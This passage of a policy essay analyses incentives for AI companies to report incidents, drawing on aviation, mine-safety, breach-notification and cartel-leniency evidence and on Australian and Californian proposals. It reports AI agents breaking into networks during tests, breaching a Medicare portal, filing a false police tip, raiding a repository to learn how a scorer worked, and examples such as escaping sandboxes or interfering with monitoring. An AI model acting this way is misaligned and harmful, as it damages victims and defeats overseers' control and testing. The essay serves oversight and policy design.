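Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can protect them from that. An AI company also fears the reactions of customers, courts and journalists, which no regulator controls. Removing the name from one of 100,000 reports hides who sent it, but removing it from a report about a frontier model might leave only three or four possible senders. Even with immunity, pilots also have a strong motive to prevent accidents because they are on the plane themselves.

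Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines as evidence that publicity can reduce harm. In that study, Hans Christensen and colleagues examined a 2010 law that required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law changed only who was likely to see them. Citations for safety violations at these owners' mines fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to file.

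This result is encouraging because the comparison isolates the law's effect fairly well, and the effect is on injuries rather than paperwork. However, federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write up the violations themselves. The law drew attention to violations that inspectors had already recorded, whereas an AI developer would mostly be reporting on itself. The study suggests that publishing incident reports would do more good once a government has inspectors.

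Laws on notifying people about stolen data had a smaller effect. US states adopted these laws in different years, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimate their effect by comparing identity-theft complaints across states from 2002 to 2009. They estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The true effect could be larger, because people who receive a notice may be more likely to complain.

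Breach laws list the types of data that trigger a notice, such as a name with a social security number, so a company can tell fairly easily whether it must send one. Nobody has a similar list of the kinds of AI agent misbehavior that should trigger a notice. How useful a notice is also depends on what the recipient can do about the incident. Someone whose social security number is stolen can freeze their credit, and Services Australia could have taken its portal offline, but a police force that receives a false tip can only disregard it.

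The strongest evidence for leniency comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. The US Justice Department had offered leniency to cartel members since 1978 but received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and extended protection to that company's cooperating employees. Applications rose to more than one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) studied cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 and found that discoveries jumped after the change and then fell below their earlier level. He estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by roughly 60% and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by a similar share. He had to infer both figures from one policy change, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

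Leniency for cartel members who confess works because each member knows that another could confess first. An AI developer with an incident in its own network has no partner that could do the same. But Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents in tests by the same contractor, Irregular, so each could have expected another to report first. If leniency went only to the first company to report an incident with a shared cause, Google might have disclosed the break-ins in July, when it learned of them. The rule would be unfair, however, to a company that took longer to search for incidents.

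A 2004 US law rewards cartel members that confess while still letting victims recover damages. Cartel members normally owe three times the damage they caused, but one that receives leniency and helps the victims' lawsuits owes only the damage it did itself. If R consisted entirely of damages and courts tripled them for concealment, reporting an AI incident would cost a company less on average than concealing it once the chance of exposure exceeded one in three.

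### Australia's 18 recommendations

The review that followed the Medicare break-in recommended that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the third recommendation. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date. Some press reports made the review sound firmer than it was. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Australia will "force AI companies to report hacks", and *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* (HeadTopics) describes a proposal that "requires" companies to report immediately.

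The journalists had some basis for the stronger wording, because ministers promised more than the review recommended. They announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill next year, so the promise is not yet binding, and officials have not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

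The proposed scope includes "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it could cover an agent that files a false police tip without breaking into anything. The fourth recommendation extends to near-misses and asks the government to explore protecting companies that report. This would build on the existing "Limited Use" rules, which are narrower than a safe harbour because a regulator can still act on the same facts if it gets them from another source. HeadTopics reports that companies that notify in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would go further than the "Limited Use" rules.

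The eighth recommendation is to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, modelled on a British law of 2010. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone senior knew about the bribe, and the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. This kind of offence suits AI agents well because no manager needs to have intended what the agent did. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

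For a company with weak controls, though, the offence would make reporting riskier, because its report would prove the harmful conduct and leave it with only the defence to argue. Parliament could reduce that risk by making prompt notification of victims count towards the defence. It would also have to define harmful conduct. Albanese called the consequences of the June break-in minor and did not directly answer when journalists asked whether it would have breached the proposed laws.

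Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Fixed fines do have this problem, but fines can also rise with a company's turnover. Australia's Privacy Act already allows penalties of up to 30% of adjusted turnover for serious breaches. A company with an adjusted turnover of $1 billion could be fined up to $300 million, more than the $200 million needed in the earlier example.

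The Australian Computer Society asked who would investigate incidents and test models under the new system. A regulator needs years to hire people who can read an agent's logs, far longer than it needs to announce penalties.

### California's plan to change the odds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for a stronger AI safety law on 18 November. They include cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding what companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline would help only if the definition of a critical safety incident also changes, because the current one probably excluded most of the incidents of 2026.

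Several less prominent proposals would make incidents more likely to be exposed. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Independent auditors would need a state licence and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A company could then no longer assume that its auditor would keep an incident private. The state would also consider assigning auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories.

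The proposal that attracted the most attention would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. These limits would have been useful in June, when the federal government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market without telling Anthropic what the threat was.

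Giving governments the power to order a shutdown can discourage reporting, because a company that reports a loss of control gives officials evidence for such an order. The recommendations limit this risk by allowing an order only when a developer can't or won't contain the system itself. A developer that reports early and shows that its own shutdown works has less reason to fear an order, and the state would require developers to demonstrate before an incident that they can shut their systems down.

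None of this is law. Newsom wants legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January. Newsom has his own reasons for hurrying, since many people expect him to run for president. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which is based on material from Newsom's office, includes praise from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but legislators should also hear from people who would pay for the audits.

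### Objections to a broad duty to report

A broad duty to report incidents can flood officials with trivial reports, as Takáts's model of banking suggests. It may also discourage investment. HeadTopics' article on the review argues that threatening to imprison AI executives could make companies reluctant to build data centres in Australia. Prison sentences could plausibly have that effect, but a duty to send a short notice is much less likely to, because a notice costs almost nothing compared with a data centre.

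Overlapping reporting duties are a more practical problem. Under current and proposed rules, a company could have to report one incident to California within 48 hours, New York within 72 hours, Brussels within two to 15 days and Canberra "rapidly", with a different definition of an incident in each place. During the first two days, the people filling in the forms may be the same people needed to interpret the logs. Governments could accept a single form and leave disagreements about what each law requires until later.

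Stolen reports could also do damage. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that reports might leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A useful account of an agent incident may list the agent's tools, permissions, memory and messages, which together describe how to repeat the incident. Over the summer, agents broke into a code repository to learn how a scorer worked, so a government should store such reports offline, or at least on a system that agents under test can't reach.

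Companies might prefer to share information among themselves. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how they used the agreement. A channel like this could have warned other developers about the faulty test setups at Irregular. It does not help a government agency or a small company that an agent attacks, because neither is a member.

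Some proposals for mandatory reporting would cover too little. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is as critical to security as nuclear power and aviation, but the legal duty to report that it proposes begins after a model is deployed, and most of the serious control incidents of 2026 happened in training or testing.

Reporting single events also works badly for harm that accumulates. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would qualify as an incident, and reporting all of them would be useless. The paper suggests that companies monitor this rate and tell the authorities when it rises abnormally, as banks do with losses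 from fraud.

### Has candour been punished?

Companies deciding whether to report the next incident will look at what happened to those that disclosed in 2026. OpenAI faced an inquiry by Senator Hawley, letters from other members of Congress, questions from an Australian parliamentary inquiry and, in November, a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over its agents' attacks. The Federal Trade Commission was also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

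If officials were punishing candour, they would have treated companies that spoke early worse than companies with similar incidents that kept quiet. Anthropic and Google are the closest comparison, since both had break-ins in Irregular's tests and Anthropic published about seven weeks earlier than Google. The congressional demands instead concentrated on OpenAI, whose attack was much more serious and whose victim had already announced it. The FTC's inquiry covers several companies, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure.

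The complaints were also mostly about what OpenAI had left out or delayed. Representative Casar's office wanted a count of earlier incidents, and Australian ministers called the company's disclosure inadequate. These complaints look like punishment for being only partly candid. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty in Australia for the break-in itself.

OpenAI's openness gave its critics material. Hawley based part of his case on the outside assessment that OpenAI had voluntarily allowed, and Casar's office took its question from a footnote in the company's account. Bonta's lawyers can also read OpenAI's public technical report. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that OpenAI should have published less, even if nobody meant to punish it for publishing.

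A handful of companies with incidents of different severity can't show whether a company fares better by reporting itself, and incidents that stayed secret attracted no inquiries. An agency could make the answer clearer by saying in advance how it will treat companies that report themselves. The US Justice Department already has such a policy for corporate crime. A company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage can normally expect to avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. The FTC could publish a similar policy for AI incidents, and later list the cases in which it gave or refused credit.

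### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be hurt

People agree on fair rules more easily when they don't know which side of a dispute they will be on. AI developers partly know their side already, since they are more likely than a police force to own the misbehaving agent. But AI companies such as Hugging Face can also be targets, and a developer whose network might be next has reason to want prompt warnings from its rivals.

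**Named contacts** are the cheapest arrangement. One might have saved days when OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in. Each developer and each government could name a person on duty at all hours, with a deputy, and somebody could call the number without warning every few months to check that one of them answers. Developers could also register with a trusted body the internet addresses that their test systems use. Hugging Face could have used such a register to find out whose address was in its logs.

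**Escalation thresholds** define which events staff must report, so a tired engineer doesn't have to judge whether an odd alert is worth delaying a test. Gomez and colleagues applied an eight-step procedure to ten incidents to decide which needed an international response. Five led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the same team designed and applied the procedure, the exercise tests its logic more than how well other people would use it.

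Two of its features would have helped OpenAI. The first is a short list of events that staff must escalate even if nobody has been harmed. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. A developer's list might include an agent that gains administrator rights nobody gave it, reaches the internet from a sandbox or interferes with monitoring. The second is to assess events with the same root cause together, as EU rules already require for banks' computer failures. Several of OpenAI's warning signs between May and July involved Artifactory. Staff treated them largely as separate problems, but someone who saw them together might have stopped the tests.

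Thresholds go out of date as models improve. California law directs a state department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). Companies should revise their own lists at least as often.

**Separating the decision to warn from decisions about how to respond** would stop political or commercial concerns from delaying a warning. A technical lead could declare an incident, set its severity and notify victims without asking the chief executive or a minister. Executives and ministers would still decide what to say publicly and how to deal with the consequences. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers, who had the final say, then reversed the engineers'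 advice.

**Recorded dissent** makes such a reversal visible. Anyone who disagrees with a decision to continue a test or delay a notice could file a short, dated objection, and someone outside the project would have to answer it in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar formal process for its own staff. Company lawyers will object that plaintiffs could use written warnings against the company, and without legal protection for these records, employees may avoid putting objections in writing. A legislature could bar the use of the records in damages suits while letting investigators read them, as it does with aviation accident reports.

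Exercises show whether these arrangements work. The Australian National Audit Office reported that 82% of the government bodies it covered had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, but the figure came from the bodies' own assessments. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations in the same audit, but a warning about its Medicare portal still spent days in the wrong place. Australia has since promised an expanded programme of national exercises, according to Tony Burke's *Securing Our Future*.

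Most cyber exercises rehearse the technical response. An exercise about disclosure would also give the participants conflicting interests. For example, a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign government's server, and the victim hasn't noticed. The company is due to release a new model in ten days, and its chief executive meets a minister from that government tomorrow. The lawyer wants to wait for the full facts, an engineer has found a password in the agent's files, and a journalist is asking questions. The organisers would record how long it takes someone to call the victim, who tried to stop the call, and whether the chief executive heard about the break-in before the meeting.

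Participants in an incident exercise should write their notification rule before drawing lots for the roles of developer, victim and regulator. Those who draw the victim's role are then subject to the delay they thought reasonable when they wrote the rule. The organisers can repeat the exercise with real staff and a real telephone number, and publish how long notification took.
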